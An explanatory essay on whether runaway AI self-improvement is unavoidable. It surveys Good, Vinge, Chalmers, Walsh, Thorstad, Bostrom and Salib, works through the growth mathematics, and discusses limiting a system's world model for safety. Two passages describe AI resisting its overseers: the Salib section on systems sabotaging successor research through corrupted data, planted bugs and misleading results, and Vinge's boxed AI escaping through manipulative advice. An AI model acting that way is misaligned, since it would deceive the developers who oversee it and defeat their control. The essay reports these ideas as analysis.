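# Whether runaway AI self-improvement is unavoidable, and whether limiting what a system models would make it safer

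## What "singularity", "unavoidable" and "abstraction" mean

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which machine intelligence drives technological change faster than people can predict or control it. In the usual account, engineers build an artificial intelligence (AI) system good enough to help design its successor, the successor is better at design, and progress accelerates from there. Some writers hold that this runaway self-improvement is unavoidable. Separate, more scattered proposals would make powerful systems safer by having them plan with a deliberately incomplete model of the world, such as one that leaves out people or the machine itself. Writers in both debates use the same words to mean different things, and a fair amount of the disagreement about the singularity shrinks once each writer's meaning is clear.

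### The word "singularity"

The word "singularity" entered the subject through *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary of the mathematician by his friend Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. His account of the conversation is one sentence long, gives no date and does not mention thinking machines. Some later writers have read them into it. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018), a survey of work on the safety of AI that would match people across a wide range of tasks, cites the obituary as evidence that von Neumann called an intelligence explosion a singularity, which Ulam's sentence does not support.

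The idea of these machines came from the British statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines. Good called what would follow an "intelligence explosion", rather than a singularity. He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

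Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, linked the word "singularity" to intelligent machines. In a 2001 interview excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, he dated his first use of "technological singularity" to a panel in 1982. The dictionary's earliest printed example is his January 1983 column in the magazine *Omni*, which compares the coming change to the centre of a black hole because nobody on this side can see in. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, gave the definition most people now quote, "a point where our models must be discarded". Vinge also noted that von Neumann had apparently been thinking of ordinary progress, whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence essential. Without it, he thought, the world would merely get a glut of technical riches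 that it never properly absorbed.

Vinge's singularity does not strictly require a machine that redesigns itself. He listed four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that "wake up" together with their users, interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

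Current usage is looser still. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told an audience at the International Monetary Fund in October 2026 that the singularity had begun. In *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) explains the term as AI speeding up science and technology so much that people find it hard to keep up, and he quotes Vinge in support. But finding it hard to keep up is a milder condition than having all one's models fail, and much of the lecture advises economists on what to expect. *AI singularity explained*, by the journalist Harsh Shivam, collects several similar announcements from 2026 by other executives, who use the same vocabulary for different positions. Sam Altman of OpenAI said "we are now, like, in the singularity", while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind placed humanity in its "foothills".

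### A loop, an explosion and an infinity

Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) offered "intelligence explosion" and "technological singularity" as two names for the same chain of events. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) more usefully treats the singularity as a hypothesised end state, the intelligence explosion as the process leading to it, and recursive self-improvement as the mechanism behind that process. The terms need separate definitions because recursive self-improvement can happen without setting off an intelligence explosion.

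Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which are then better at building AI. A language model that writes some of the code for training its successor is part of such a loop, even if people choose the experiments and judge the results. Many writers use the phrase more strictly. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*, Clark used it in May 2026 to mean a system that trains a more powerful successor with no human involved, and he gave that roughly a 60 percent chance by the end of 2028. In his October lecture he claimed only that AI is contributing to its own development, so he could announce the singularity without claiming that the strict form had been achieved. Altman drew a similar distinction in a 2025 essay that Shivam quotes, describing a "larval version" of recursive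 self-improvement that he said was different from an AI updating its own code completely autonomously.

Zhang and colleagues adopt a scheme from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy that sorts kinds of self-modification by what changes. A computer virus that rewrites its own code to avoid detection modifies itself without getting better at anything. A program that uses a fixed method to search for better neural-network designs gets better results, but the method stays the same and the gains shrink. In strong self-improvement, each round makes the system better at improving itself. Zhang and colleagues judge that no deployed system has convincingly done this. Their standard concerns systems working by themselves, though, and a laboratory whose staff use good AI tools could speed up a great deal without meeting it.

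An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in machine capability caused by machines improving machines. Machines can keep improving machines without causing one. If the first round of improvement adds 10 points to some measure of capability, the next adds 5, the next 2.5, and so on, then every system helps to build a better one, but the total gain never reaches 20 points.

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where an equation goes to infinity and, as SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* explains, no longer gives physically meaningful results. Some growth equations reach infinity at a definite date, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity, but exponential growth never does. The invented figures below show three quantities that start at 1 and reach 2 in year 5.

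| Year | Linear (adds 0.2 a year) | Exponential (doubles every 5 years) | Faster than exponential (each doubling takes half as long as the last) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2.5 | 1.50 | 1.41 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 7.5 | 2.50 | 2.83 | 4.00 |
| 9 | 2.80 | 3.48 | 10.00 |
| 9.9 | 2.98 | 3.94 | 100.00 |
| 10 | 3.00 | 4.00 | no value |
| 20 | 5.00 | 16.00 | no value |

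In the right-hand column, the first doubling takes 5 years, the next 2.5, and the next 1.25, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten years. The exponential quantity passes a million at year 100 but remains finite at every later date. Early measurements are a poor guide to the kind of growth, because in year 2.5 the quantity that grows to infinity is the smallest of the three.

Growth can also be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity. If successive doublings took 5 years, then 5/2, 5/3, 5/4 and so on, each would be quicker than the last, but the total time would have no limit. A capability that rose a thousandfold in a year and then levelled off would surely count as an explosion, even though its equation never reaches infinity. When an equation does reach infinity, it is sensible to conclude that it stopped describing the world some time earlier. Everitt and colleagues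 therefore advise against taking the word in its strict mathematical sense when discussing AI, and explain it as a point where our models break.

All of this assumes that intelligence can be measured. The computer scientist Toby Walsh, whose objections to the singularity Everitt and colleagues summarise, points out that nobody has settled how to measure it, and that growth which looks exponential on one scale can look linear on another. For example, plotting the logarithm of the table's exponential column gives a straight line. A claim that intelligence is growing exponentially therefore means little unless its author says which measure of intelligence is growing that way.

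### What "unavoidable" could mean

People who call the singularity unavoidable may be making a claim about intelligence, the course of research, or politics.

The claim about intelligence is that an explosion follows from the nature of intelligence alone, because any machine above a certain level of ability could design a better one, which could do the same in turn. Good wrote in this spirit that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow the first ultraintelligent machine. Walsh opposes the claim with general arguments about minds and computation, suggesting that intelligence may have an upper bound or that improvements may become harder to find. Even if the claim is true, it does not establish when an explosion would happen or that anyone will build the first machine.

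The claim about research is more modest. It says that an explosion will come if people go on developing AI. The explosion might come for reasons unconnected with the nature of intelligence, such as cheap computing power, large budgets and a good supply of unsolved but solvable engineering problems. Evidence about laboratories, costs and rates of progress is therefore directly relevant to this claim. The claim doesn't cover what happens if development stops. In the 1983 column reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, Vinge remarked that a writer who wants to set an intelligible story more than a century ahead needs a nuclear war in between.

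The political claim is that nobody will be able to stop development, whatever it leads to. Vinge held this view, writing that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He argued that whoever forbids an advance in automation only ensures that someone else gets it first.

A person can accept one of these and reject the others. Vinge himself was sure of the political claim, that people would bring about the singularity if they could, but unsure of the rest. In the same essay he considered that the singularity might never happen. If single neurons compute far more than most people believed, he wrote, the computers of 1993 might fall short of the brain by as much as ten orders of magnitude, and hardware progress might level off too early for a singularity to occur. Vinge's *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a 2007 talk called "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?".

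The opposite combination is just as coherent. Shivam reports that in July 2026, more than 1,100 researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked governments to prepare tools for slowing frontier AI development in case that becomes necessary. The signatories may disagree about whether an explosion is coming, but their request makes little sense unless they think development can be slowed. Someone else might think the commercial race can't be stopped but expect it to produce better products every year without an explosion.

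The plain prediction that the singularity will come requires at least the claim about research and some reason to think that development will continue. The political claim would supply that reason. A steep rise in test scores may be evidence that AI research can speed itself up, and a history of failed treaties may be evidence that a new one wouldn't hold, but neither is evidence for the other claim.

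### Abstraction, and what it limits

An abstraction is a representation that keeps some distinctions and drops others. A metro map, for example, keeps the lines, the order of the stations and the places to change, but drops distances and most of what lies above ground. A passenger can use it to plan a journey across the city, but it doesn't show when two stations on different lines are a short walk apart, so someone who had only the map would never think of walking between them.

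Good gave his own everyday example. A listener tends to remember which word a speaker used and forget its precise sound, because that leaves less to remember and less information to handle. The listener may also remember something else about the sound if it mattered. Which details an abstraction can leave out depends on its purpose, which in both these cases is economy.

The safety proposals apply abstraction to a system's world model, the representation it uses to predict what will happen, including the effects of its own actions. Vinge wrote that people can "internalize the world" and try out what-ifs in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. A chess program looks ahead using a much smaller model, which represents squares, pieces and legal moves but not the opponent's mood, the room or its power supply. Abstraction as a safeguard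 means deliberately making such omissions in a more capable system, so that its world model leaves out people, the physical surroundings and the machine itself. Leaving out the machine would remove much of what researchers call situational awareness, which is a system's knowledge of what it is, how its developers train and test it, and where it runs. "Abstraction" is not the settled name of a research programme, and the proposals appear under several names and do not form a single school.

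Limiting what a system represents is different from limiting how it communicates. A computer with no network connection, whose operators read its answers off a single screen, may still represent those operators in detail, having learned about them from its training text. A program that forecasts river levels may take in data from thousands of sensors over the open internet without representing any people.

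Limiting what a system models also differs from limiting its general ability. Developers can limit general ability by giving a system less computing power or a smaller network, which makes it worse at most things, including harmless ones. A narrow world model need not have this effect, since chess programs have narrow world models and play far better than any human. But leaving things out of a model still removes some abilities. A map without distances can't be used to advise someone on walking, and a system that cannot represent people will be bad at any task that depends on what people want.

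Vinge's case against confinement illustrates the difference. He asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house with limited data access to the outside, under masters who think a million times more slowly. He argued that over some years of their own time, the prisoner could devise "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom. He also considered building rules into the machine, but objected that rules strict enough to be safe would make it clearly less able than its unrestricted rivals, so competition would favour the dangerous kind. Confinement limits the machine's channels to the outside, and rules, on his account, end up limiting its ability. He does not suppose a gap in the machine's knowledge in either case. The prisoner's escape plan depends on knowing that there are masters, that they act on advice, and that there is an outside to get to.

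## The argument that machine intelligence must run away, premise by premise

Some people argue that an intelligence explosion follows from the nature of intelligence. In Good's 1965 version of the argument, an ultraintelligent machine would design better machines than people can, which would lead to an explosion.

Much of this is true by definition. An ultraintelligent machine has to beat people at everything, including engineering, so Good's machine is a better designer than people from the start. But we can't tell from the definition how much better the next machine will be, or whether the one after that will be better again. If the gains shrink quickly enough, there will be no intelligence explosion, even if all of Good's premises are true.

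### Chalmers's version

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt the argument so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step fails. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

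1. Absent defeaters, people will build AI within centuries.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades, absent defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades, on the same condition.
4. So, absent defeaters, AI++ will arrive within centuries, give or take a few decades.

Chalmers meant these periods as cautious estimates, since many advocates of the idea expected decades rather than centuries. In 2010 he wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

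In the 2010 paper, Chalmers defines a "defeater" narrowly, as something that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using an ability to create intelligent systems. A nuclear war would therefore be a defeater, but a ceiling on intelligence just above the human level would not, because then the ability would be missing and premise 3 would be false. The words "absent defeaters" have annoyed some readers. A write-up of a talk in which Chalmers presented the argument, published by the technology-ethics think tank IEET, interprets them more broadly as "absent anything that may get in the way". Almost anything will happen if nothing stops it, so the argument is nearly empty on that reading.

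Chalmers divides defeaters into situational ones (disasters and resource shortages) and motivational ones (disinclination and active prevention). Any of them could arise on the way to AI, AI+ or AI++. He admits that shortages are hard to classify, because a designer without materials could be said either to lack the ability or to have it but be unable to use it. Scarce computing power would be hard to classify for the same reason.

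### There will be AI

Chalmers supports this premise mainly with emulation, the close simulation of a brain. A brain is a machine in that its parts obey physical laws. People are getting better at simulating such machines, and a close enough simulation would behave roughly as the original does. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, ought to produce it much faster.

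Several philosophers have denied that a brain is a computer. Roger Penrose holds that it relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers answers that the machine in his argument need not be a conventional computer, and that if brains use some exotic physical process, engineers may be able to use it too. John Searle objects that a perfect simulation of a brain might still have no mind. Chalmers sets this aside by measuring intelligence by behaviour alone, since a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious.

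The argument from evolution has fared worse. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that intelligence may have evolved on very few planets, by extraordinary luck, and that anyone who wonders about it must live on one of them. In that case, its appearance here is little evidence of how hard it is to produce. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his response to 26 commentaries, Chalmers still thought the argument worth taking seriously but decided it was best to rest the premise on emulation.

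The best-known sceptics about runaway growth don't dispute this step. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) predicted machines of superhuman intelligence within 30 or 40 years and denied only that their intelligence would then grow exponentially. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) granted for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, and argued against the growth that is supposed to follow.

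### AI leads to AI+

Chalmers calls a method of making intelligent systems extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent ones. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible, because nobody knows how to improve the process to produce a genius. Emulation isn't clearly extendible either, because copying an ordinary brain more exactly doesn't make it more intelligent. So the technology that best supports the first premise gives little direct support to the second. Chalmers replies that emulated researchers running on fast hardware, and the experiments people could do on them, would help the search for an extendible method. He expects machine learning to be extendible already, so that if it produces AI, people will soon produce AI+ by improving the learning algorithm or lengthening the training.

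Walsh quotes this last claim and rejects it. He says that progress in learning algorithms has been neither rapid nor easy, and that an algorithm often reaches a limit on a task that no amount of tweaking can raise. He credits the successes of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, largely to bigger data sets and bigger networks.

The objection is weaker against this premise than it seems. Getting from AI to AI+ takes only a modest improvement, which people can make themselves, so the system doesn't have to improve its own algorithm. When the computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that no method is extendible without limit, Chalmers similarly replied that this premise needs only a small, finite extension. And in Walsh's own account, people extended deep learning a long way by adding data and processors.

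Walsh also argues that human intelligence is nothing special, just one region on a spectrum from cockroach through mouse to human. He uses this to argue against treating the human level as the point where runaway improvement begins. But if the human level isn't special, it would be a strange coincidence for a successful method to stop improving exactly there. A method that learned only by imitating people might stop there, since its examples would come from people. Other methods exist, though, and chess programs passed the best human players long ago.

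### AI+ leads to AI++

This step is supposed to produce the explosion. It depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose people have intelligence 100 and the best machine they can design has 110. The machine is 10 percent more intelligent than its designers. If it is therefore at least 10 percent better at designing machines, its best design will have at least 121. That machine's best design will have at least 133, and so on. By mathematical induction, the sequence eventually passes any level.

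McDermott thought the induction was flawed because a series of ever smaller increases can approach a limit. But Chalmers, who had raised the possibility of shrinking gains himself, had stipulated a minimum increase per generation. Shrinking gains are therefore a reason to doubt the proportionality thesis rather than a fault in the induction. The table shows how much the outcome depends on how fast the gains shrink. Its figures are invented, and the first gain is always 10 percent.

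| Each percentage gain, relative to the one before | Final level (start = 1) | Generations to reach 100 times the start |
|---|---|---|
| The same | No limit | 49 |
| 99 percent of it | About 17,000 | 65 |
| 90 percent of it | 2.65 | Never |
| Half of it | 1.21 | Never |

So the thesis need not be exactly true, and Chalmers notes that it only has to hold for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. But a shortfall too small to notice easily in any single generation determines whether the process yields a machine thousands of times better or one just under three times better. The induction also doesn't establish how long the process would take. To argue for "within decades" rather than just "eventually", Chalmers assumes that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than brains.

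Walsh also argues that diminishing returns could keep the total gain bounded. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replies that shrinking gains can still add up without limit, as the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on does. The mathematics is correct, but the sum grows very slowly, taking 12,367 terms to pass 10 and more than 272 million to pass 20. A system that gained intelligence on this schedule, with a new generation every day, would need about 34 years to gain the first 10 units and roughly 750,000 years to reach 20. Yampolskiy has shown that diminishing returns don't imply a ceiling, but not that they allow an explosion. He also suggests, only as a possibility, that a better system might make more important discoveries, so that returns don't diminish at all.

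Chalmers offers little direct evidence for proportionality. He remarks that the gap in design ability between the computing pioneer Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet made the difference between a computer and "nothing of importance". Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made. He also objects that the example concerns design ability, while the thesis is about intelligence. Plenty of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and far worse at designing computers. Replacing "intelligence" with "design ability" throughout doesn't fix the example, because it isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything, or that his advantage over the average person was small.

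Walsh similarly argues that being intelligent enough to do a task is different from being able to improve one's intelligence at it. He considers this one of the strongest arguments against a singularity. In 2016 he wrote that deep-learning systems had become much better at recognising speech without improving deep learning itself. Humans are no better at improving their own intelligence. IQ scores have risen only slowly over a century, and raising one's own is as slow and painful as ever.

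Yampolskiy replies that a superintelligent system is by definition better than people at everything, including AI research, so it will improve its successor if improvement is possible. But this doesn't answer Walsh, because they disagree about how a system would become superintelligent in the first place. Yampolskiy himself calls Walsh's objection probably the strongest one to an intelligence explosion. His better reply is a list of advantages that software has over brains: it can work without breaks, and people or programs can copy it and edit its source code quickly. These advantages weaken the comparison with human IQ, because nobody has been able to edit a brain. Walsh's example of speech recognisers is weak evidence about systems that can write and test code, because speech recognisers were never meant to do AI research.

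Walsh also complains that proponents treat the human level as a tipping point without saying whether they mean the level of an average person or of the cleverest person who ever lived. Yampolskiy defends the special status of human intelligence with the Church–Turing thesis, roughly the claim that a person with unlimited time and paper can compute exactly what a universal computer can. But as Chalmers observed in answer to another critic, mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein may all belong to the same computational class, so belonging to it doesn't mark out a level of ability. Chalmers's argument doesn't need a human threshold anyway. It could start with a system well below the human level if that system could design something better than itself, although people are the clearest candidates so far for having that ability.

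Thorstad argues against proportionality on the grounds that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without restocking it: the fish that are easy to catch go first, and the rest are warier and live deeper. He cites falling research productivity in medicine, farming and computer chips. Replacing human researchers with artificial ones wouldn't make the remaining problems any easier. He grants that machines would be better at keeping up with a large body of knowledge, which is one cause of the decline, and that many models of an explosion already include declining productivity. So declining productivity alone doesn't rule out an explosion, which depends on whether the researchers improve faster than the problems get harder.

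Thorstad also warns against assuming that fast growth will last. World population grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and one well-known model from 1960 implied that it would become infinite by 2026. Demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion. The warning is weaker against Chalmers than against people who expect an explosion within months. Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing at 2 percent a year would increase a thousandfold in about 350 years, which he considers too slow for an explosion. Such growth could still produce AI++ within centuries, but not within the decades Chalmers allows for the last step.

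Absolute limits are a weaker reason for doubt. Walsh mentions the speed of light, quantum uncertainty and problems that no computer can solve. Chalmers argues that there is little reason to think human cognition is close to any physical limit, and that it would be surprising if evolution had happened to reach one. Yampolskiy adds that a superintelligent system wouldn't have to solve unsolvable problems, because solvable ones exist at every level of difficulty. Walsh is right that nobody knows the limits are far away, but he gives no evidence that they are near.

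### What would be growing

The argument also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Chalmers concedes that if it works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another. He therefore restricts it to scales that match the ordinary idea of a far more intelligent machine, and he also gives a version that does not rely on the concept of intelligence. That version requires an ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, where better programmers can build still better ones. Improving that ability must also improve others that people care about, such as doing science.

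The second requirement could fail if programming ability improves greatly while the ability to make peace or cure diseases barely improves. Chalmers calls this a correlation obstacle, and thinks it is an open question how closely such abilities are correlated. He points out that a brilliant programmer with no talent for medicine might still be able to build a system that is good at it.

Measuring machine intelligence by hardware can be badly misleading. Thorstad notes that the number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, which few people would claim. He reports that exponential increases in computing power produced roughly linear gains in performance in chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding. Anyone who still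 holds that intelligence grew 33-million-fold has to explain why a further millionfold increase would be so momentous when the last one wasn't.

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, distinguishes an explosion of intelligence from an explosion of speed. The argument for a speed explosion goes back to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and that human-level machines take over the research. After two years they run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on until year four, when speed would become infinite. Physical law rules out infinite speed. Each new generation of computers also has to be built, which Hutter expects factory robots to do.

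Hutter then asks who would notice an intelligence explosion. He imagines a society of intelligent programs living in a simulated world. If everything in that world, including the clocks, speeds up together, it isn't clear that the inhabitants could feel any change. Outside observers would see events accelerate until they could no longer record them. Eventually they might see something like random noise, since perfectly compressed information looks random to anyone without the key. Hutter asks whether an intelligence explosion has happened if neither group observes one. The scenario is remote, but it is a good reason to tie claims about growing intelligence to something people can check, such as which problems a system solves.

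Faster thinking alone might not achieve much. Walsh borrows an example from Vinge: a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. Yampolskiy answers that nobody has given a dog thousands of years of training, and that the matter will remain speculation until someone can run the experiment on a simulated dog. This answer does little to support the case for an explosion. Everitt and colleagues cite a more promising reply, that an artificial system might have better mental representations than people do, and so think better as well as faster. Chalmers agrees with Walsh that speed isn't intelligence, but he has a fallback argument that a limited gain in intelligence combined with a very large gain in speed would have some of the same effects as an explosion.

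### Bostrom's ratio

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes the growth of intelligence with a ratio:

dI/dt = O / R

The left-hand side is the rate at which a system's intelligence, I, increases. O is optimisation power, the quality-adjusted design effort going into the system. R is recalcitrance, the effort needed for each further unit of intelligence. Once a machine does its own design work, O rises as the machine improves, but growth accelerates only if O rises proportionally faster than R.

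Whether it does depends on R. Suppose that intelligence starts at 1 and that the machine supplies all the effort, so that O equals I. If R stays at about 7.2, intelligence doubles every five years and takes some 50 years to grow a thousandfold. If R rises with intelligence and equals 5 times I, growth is linear, and a thousandfold increase takes almost 5,000 years. If R falls as intelligence rises and equals 10 divided by I, the increase takes just under 10 years, and the equation makes intelligence infinite at year 10. The ratio is a convenient way to state the question of returns, but it doesn't answer it, because it gives steady progress, exponential growth or a finite-time singularity depending on what one assumes about R.

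Bostrom answers that recalcitrance may fall in inverse proportion to intelligence. Thorstad reports that in Bostrom's model, the first doubling of intelligence takes 7.5 months, and a thousandfold increase is complete just before the equation reaches infinity at month 18. As evidence, Bostrom cites the doubling of computing capacity about every 18 months, which he supposes took roughly constant effort. Thorstad objects that computing capacity isn't intelligence, as the transistor figures show, and that the effort behind its growth was far from constant. If each doubling took more research than the one before, the historical record points to rising recalcitrance.

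Bostrom has other reasons for expecting low recalcitrance. For example, developers could train a system on the whole Library of Congress, run it on more hardware, or find a single decisive software insight. Thorstad accepts that more data and better hardware would bring improvements but sees no reason to think they would be large and sustained enough for an explosion. He regards the appeal to a decisive insight as a restatement of the original hope.

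One way to make progress is to look at a particular ability. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, chose prediction, because a system needs it for almost everything else. His idealised predictor starts with a prior, meaning the probability it gives to each hypothesis before seeing any data, and revises it by Bayes's rule:

P(hypothesis given data) = P(data given hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) / P(data)

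Such a system can predict better in four ways. It can calculate more accurately, until the calculation is exact. It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It could have a better prior, but Benthall argues that it can't choose one intelligently, because the prior is by definition whatever it didn't learn from data. Or it can get better data, but only by interacting with the world. He concludes that a system can't go far just by rewriting itself, and that it would mainly need faster hardware and better data, both of which come from outside.

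This argument is useful against the idea that a program could become superintelligent overnight by editing its own code. It is less useful against the idea of runaway improvement at an AI company, which routinely buys hardware and collects data. Benthall also doesn't establish how far existing systems are from the limits he describes, and if they are far away, progress towards them could still look explosive. His point about priors suits an idealised predictor better than a laboratory, where engineers try several designs and keep the one that learns best, in effect using data to choose among priors. Benthall himself says the argument isn't decisive. He expects no explosion if hardware and data become harder to find as a system improves, but whether they do is again a question about returns.

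### Someone has to want the next machine

So far the argument concerns what machines would be able to build. A further assumption is that somebody will use this ability. Chalmers places this among the defeaters, but it deserves to be a premise of its own because he thinks motivation is the most likely thing to prevent an explosion, if anything does. Hutter agrees that disinclination is the most likely obstacle, though he doesn't consider it very likely. He compares the difficulty of resisting AI research to the slow progress of talks on climate change.

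Bostrom's reason for expecting machines to want improvement is that greater intelligence helps with almost any goal. A system that wants to make paper clips will make more of them if it is cleverer, so it has a reason to become cleverer. The law professor Peter Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, turns this reasoning around. People have cause to fear a machine that is more capable than they are and has different goals. An AI contemplating a more capable successor is in the same position. (Salib uses words such as "fear" and "want" for how a goal-directed system would behave, without assuming that it has feelings.)

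Salib argues that passing an AI's goal on to its successor is harder than it looks. He imagines an AI whose developers rewarded it for making paper clips, and which learned to value bending metal into the shape of a paper clip. It trains a successor with the same reward, but the successor discovers that casting is more efficient and learns to value casting instead. The successor makes more paper clips, but by the first AI's values it is a rival that wastes metal.

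Researchers have seen the underlying problem in practice. In an experiment that Salib cites, an AI learned to open chests with keys in a virtual world where keys were scarce. When the researchers moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key, although half were useless. To pass on its actual values, an AI would have to locate them among billions of numerical parameters, which people don't know how to do either. Making exact copies of itself might not help, because if its goal is to maximise the metal that it bends itself, each copy has a competing goal. Salib thinks faster hardware would be a safer kind of improvement but might require something as conspicuous as building a chip factory.

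An AI would hold back on these grounds only if it could see the danger and did not yet know how to align a successor with its own goals. Salib expects systems to recognise the danger first, then become able to improve themselves, and solve alignment last. He observes that most people can follow the argument for the danger, few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will plateau at roughly the human level, "at least if AIs have their way".

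AI systems that object to building a successor may not be able to stop a company from doing it. The company decides whether to train the successor, and it can assign the work to systems that have no preference. Salib notes that people might improve AI with narrow tools that lack situational awareness, run millions of human-level systems together, or push past the human level directly. Systems that objected would have to resist. He suggests that they might corrupt data, plant bugs or produce results that lead researchers into dead ends, and that a small number of them could coordinate more easily than rival laboratories can. But developers would be watching them and could retrain or replace them, and would presumably treat a refusal to work on the next model as a fault to correct.

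People's behaviour also counts against Salib's prediction. They can recognise the danger of building a machine they can't align, yet they keep building, which he attributes partly to competition between firms and between countries. His argument is a good reason to doubt that machines left to themselves would automatically pursue self-improvement, but it would start to matter in practice only if companies let their systems decide whether and how to train successors. Until then, the motives that matter are those of the companies and of whoever can restrain them.

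### The premise that carries the weight

Chalmers's argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion must reject at least one premise. The third premise is the most open to challenge, particularly its proportionality thesis. Walsh, a leading sceptic, expects human-level AI and a modest step beyond it, and a lack of motivation would prevent an explosion but wouldn't show that one was impossible. The proportionality thesis is the empirical claim that designers improve at least as fast as the remaining improvements become harder to find. No definition of intelligence guarantees it, and none of the general arguments against it rules it out. A hundredfold gain in steps of 10 percent would require it to hold for 49 generations in a row, or very nearly hold for somewhat longer. The only way to find out whether it does is to measure how much each round of improvement contributes to the next.

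## When improvement feeds on itself: returns, limits and the mathematics

When a machine uses its intelligence to become more intelligent, its further progress depends on how much each improvement helps it make the next. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), a technical report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called this the question of "returns on cognitive reinvestment". People had already cited human evolution, the progress of computer chips and the improvement of chess programs as evidence, but disagreed about how to interpret it. Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down its return-on-investment curve, so that it would have to state which assumptions past observations had already ruled out. Much of the later work uses a single family of curves.

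### One equation, three kinds of growth

The family comes from the equation

dI/dt = k × I^p

This is Bostrom's ratio with a particular assumption about recalcitrance, where I is capability. The constant k sets the initial rate of progress. The exponent p describes how strongly capability feeds back into progress, since doubling I multiplies the rate by 2^p.

Let capability, I, start at 1. Its relative growth rate is k × I^(p−1), and there are three cases. If p equals 1, this rate is constant and growth is exponential. If p is below 1, the rate falls as capability rises, so each doubling takes longer than the last. Capability still eventually passes every finite level, but it does not become infinite at any date.

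If p is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the one before it by a factor of 2^(p−1). The doubling times form a shrinking geometric series, which has a finite sum. To find that sum, take the time needed for each small gain dI, which is dI divided by k × I^p, and add up these times from I = 1 to infinity. The result is

blow-up time = 1 / (k × (p − 1))

If k is 1 per year, the singularity comes after one year when p = 2, five years when p = 1.2 and twenty years when p = 1.05.

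Real progress is unlikely to follow the equation exactly. But *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) shows that a quantity growing at least as fast as the equation with p above 1 must become infinite by the same date or sooner. It also shows that there is no blow-up if p is 1 or less and k stays bounded. Buying more chips raises k, so the second result does not rule out a blow-up for a company whose purchases have no limit.

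### From research effort to the exponent

To say anything about p, one needs a theory of how research produces progress. The usual choice is an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* how recent writers apply it to AI. A is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it does with a given amount of computing power. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ accounts for duplicated work and the difficulty of coordinating people. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.52 times as fast. The exponent β accounts for good ideas becoming harder to find. If β is 0.4 and the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of efficiency lowers its percentage growth rate by 24 percent.

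While people do the research, L is however many of them a company hires. Once AI can do it equally well, the amount of labour depends on the software. A program that needs half as much computing power can run as twice as many copies on the same chips, so L becomes computing power multiplied by A. Putting this into Jones's equation, with computing power held constant, gives the equation of the previous section with

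p = 1 + λ − β

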